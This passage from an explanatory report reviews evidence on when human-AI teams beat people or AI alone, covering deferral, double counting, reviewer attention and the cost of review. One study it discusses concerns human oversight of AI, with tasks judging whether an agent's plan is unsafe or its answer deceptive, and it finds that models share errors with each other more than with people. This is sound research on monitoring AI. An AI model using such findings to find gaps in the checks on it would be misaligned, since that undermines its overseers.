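The largest collection of evidence is in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They gathered every experiment they could find from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 106 experiments covered tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. To compare the results on one scale, they divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

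| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. The estimate of how much AI helped is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favoured studies in which it did. Improving on people alone is also easier than beating the stronger of the two. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies found an improvement because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have improved just by always taking its advice.

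One research team tested people on two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but another reason is that a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

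The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed follow the same pattern. In three, clinicians working with the AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In each of those three, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, though by only one point in a study of spinal X-rays. In the other four, the AI was stronger than the clinicians, and their bad overrides outnumbered their good ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

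This split is only a tendency. For example, loan evaluators who saw rich information and the algorithm's reasons did better with a highly accurate algorithm than either did alone. Results also varied enormously across the 106 experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference overall, which is consistent with the fraud-review results.

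Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments that told participants whether their answers were right. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When they had both, combinations tended to do better (+0.30), although that estimate is compatible with no gain. No study varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback matters, security teams and lenders would struggle to provide it, because an analyst may never learn that a closed alert was real and a loan takes months or years to default.

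### Small gains with newer models

The literature search for the meta-analysis ended in June 2023, before current models were released. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that the meta-analysis mostly pools studies of simple classifiers and may not describe work with today's systems. Two studies from 2026 used language models.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reported a test with questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. On the 952 test questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of ordinary people recruited online was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between the two answers scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. As the paper acknowledges, that is far too small for the study to distinguish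 from chance. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule would have scored only about 78%.

The October study, by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked more promising at first. It used 3,957 items related to the oversight of AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or its answer deceptive. The researchers deliberately picked tasks that were hard for models. Committees of three people scored 62.5%, and the model Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the people or the model had it would therefore have scored 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

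None of the methods that Shi and colleagues tried came close to consistently beating the better of the person and the model. They combined people's and models' answers in 260 ways, and the results averaged 0.3 points below the better side. Even that figure overstates how well the methods work, because for each combination they used the selection rule that did best on the test items.

A figure such as 78.0% shows how often at least one side is right. It does not show that anyone could tell which side that is, so the right software would not necessarily achieve that accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, even a coin toss would be right on half of any model's errors. In the 100-case example, perfect selection between the model and a coin would give 95 correct answers, one more than perfect selection between the model and the person.

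Showing people the AI's work made them less likely to correct its mistakes. In one version, they saw the model's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a manager who tracked only that number would have missed both effects. Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Two suggested answers helped people when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

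Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its search results without its verdict. The eSentire study suggested the same for security assistants. But the raters in both 2026 studies were not experts, and an experienced analyst might have caught more of the models' errors.

### Choosing which cases go to people

Instead of showing people advice on every case, an organisation can divide the cases between people and the model. Researchers call one way of doing this learned deferral, or learning to defer:

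1. Collect past cases for which the model's answer, a person's unaided answer and the true outcome are all known.
2. Train a program to predict, from the features of a case, how likely each side is to be right.
3. Send each new case to the side with the higher chance, after allowing for the cost of a person's time.

The person typically decides without seeing the model's answer, so it cannot sway them. The simpler and more common method, which the review band also uses, sends people the cases where the model is least confident. But the model's confidence doesn't measure how well a person would do, and cases that are hard for a model may be even harder for a person. Suppose a lender has 200 applications of two types.

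| Type of application | Model right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with complicated debts | 60 | 50 |
| 100 with a new job that an officer can check by phone | 85 | 95 |

The model alone gets 145 cases right. If the lender sends officers the cases where the model's confidence is low, they get the ones with complicated debts, and the total falls to 135. A deferral system would instead send them the cases with new jobs, raising the total to 155. Better calibration would not help, because the model's confidence could already be exactly right for both types of case.

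In Xu and colleagues' study, people did worse than GPT-5-mini even on questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these questions, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time. Confidence also fails to flag the questions that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Shi and colleagues measured how often a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 73% for Claude Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini. On the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, it was about 50%, so confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

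Shi and colleagues tested a version of learned deferral that uses the person's and the model's stated confidence to predict whether each is right, and it did not consistently help. This version also saves no labour, since a person has to answer each case before stating their confidence. A lender would struggle with the first step above, because it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The records also go out of date whenever the reviewers or the model change.

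People and models can also pool independent answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that cancelled out. Combining several people with several models gave the best results. A hospital might pay for that on a difficult case, but a SOC could not have several analysts judge each of its 3,000 daily alerts.

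### When the person and the model know the same things

People and models make different mistakes partly because they know different things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this, in which the AI's advice helps by adding information the person lacks but does harm when the person misuses it. If the harm outweighs the benefit, the person would do better without the advice.

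The misuse they study is double counting, as when a loan specialist takes one low credit score as two warnings. The share of the AI's facts that the person already has is the overlap:

overlap = facts that both have / facts that the AI has.

For a simple version, let each fact be an equally noisy clue to some number, such as a borrower's true income, and let the average squared error from a single fact be 1. Someone who weighs n separate facts properly has an error of 1/n. If a person has p facts, the AI has a, and they share s, then a person who counts the shared facts twice has an error of

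(p + a + 2s) / (p + a)².

A person with six facts has an error of 1/6, or 0.167. Advice from an AI with four facts the person lacks reduces the error to 10/100, or 0.10. If the person already had all four, the advice raises the error to 18/100, or 0.18, even though it contains nothing false. The same formula gives the range in which a person with advice has a lower error than either the person or the AI alone.

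| Overlap | Number of facts the AI must have |
|---|---|
| 25% | Fewer than about 16 |
| 50% | Fewer than about 10 |
| 75% | Between 3 and about 7 |
| 100% | No number works |

The range of AI performance in which the team beats both the person and the AI narrows as overlap grows. At 75% overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse, and a strong one does better alone. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as long as successive AI systems draw on the same pool of data, so improvements eventually carry the AI past the range's upper limit. They conclude that the AI alone will outperform the team unless people learn to use advice better.

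That conclusion depends on the double counting. A person who counted every fact once would never do worse than the model, and would do better with even one fact that the model lacked. Reviewers therefore help more by gathering new facts than by rereading the ones the model used. For example, a loan officer can reduce the overlap with the model by phoning an applicant's employer instead of going through the same credit file again.

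New information is especially valuable when bad cases are rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag alone means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83% chance if their errors are independent. The same arithmetic would apply to security alerts. If the analyst simply repeated the model's reasoning, the chance would still be 6.5% after the second flag.

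### Attention and the quality of the AI

The Bayesian model assumes that the person reads the case as carefully as before. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong math skills. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Dell’Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told them how accurate it was.

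| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Average time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate version. Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate AI.

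The result is clear for time but not for accuracy. The one-point gap between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a score that also counted recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

The title also describes only part of what went wrong. Recruiters who had fallen asleep and accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, not 74%. They followed it on roughly 74% of applications, which by the override equation means about 8 good overrides and 18 bad ones per 100 applications. They looked too briefly to find the AI's errors, yet still overruled it often. An employer free to automate this screening would have done best by using the 85% AI alone. Buying a worse AI to keep recruiters attentive would have lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with that.

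### What stronger models do to the case for review

Even a reviewer who is always attentive becomes less useful as the model improves. For example, a reviewer might correct 60% of the model's errors and wrongly overrule 2% of its right answers.

| Model right, of 1,000 cases | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Right with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | 18 | 942 |
| 970 | 18 | 19 | 969 |
| 990 | 6 | 20 | 976 |

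The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but once the model is right about 97% of the time, its errors are so rare that most of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. This is the same base-rate problem Axelsson described in intrusion detection, with the reviewer as the detector and the model's errors as the attacks.

Margondai and colleagues find that on well-defined tasks where AI has overtaken human experts, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or passing it in one to two years. Human reviewers do not improve at that rate, and may get worse. After one group of hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, the rate at which experienced doctors found growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a first sign of lost skill, but a contested one, because there were only 19 doctors and the patients before and after differed.

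Costs can still justify reviewing a very accurate model's decisions. In the bottom row, review is worthwhile before wages if a good override saves more than about 3.3 times what a bad one costs. Overrides that catch missed intrusions easily meet that standard. With loans, the cost of review can outweigh the net savings. At the earlier cost of 50 per review, checking 1,000 applications costs 50,000. Preventing six defaults saves 54,000, but wrongly refusing 20 good applicants costs 20,000, so the lender loses 16,000 overall. It would do better to review only the applications where an officer can find out something new.

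A company might also replace the human reviewer with a second model. Shi and colleagues compared the two options and found that Claude Sonnet and Gemini shared more of their errors with each other than either did with people. Choosing the correct answer whenever either member of a pair gave it would have been right 74.9% of the time for the two models, and at least 78.1% for either model paired with people. This supports keeping some human judgement, although the study compared one extra model with the votes of three people, who cost far more.

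Margondai and colleagues expect people to move from doing tasks to specifying them, verifying results and overseeing the system. They add that this shift appears in experiments but is barely visible in labour-market data. The arithmetic in the table also applies to verification. Verification works best where answers are easy to check, like the results of the university agent's log searches, but a verifier cannot look up whether an applicant will repay a loan.
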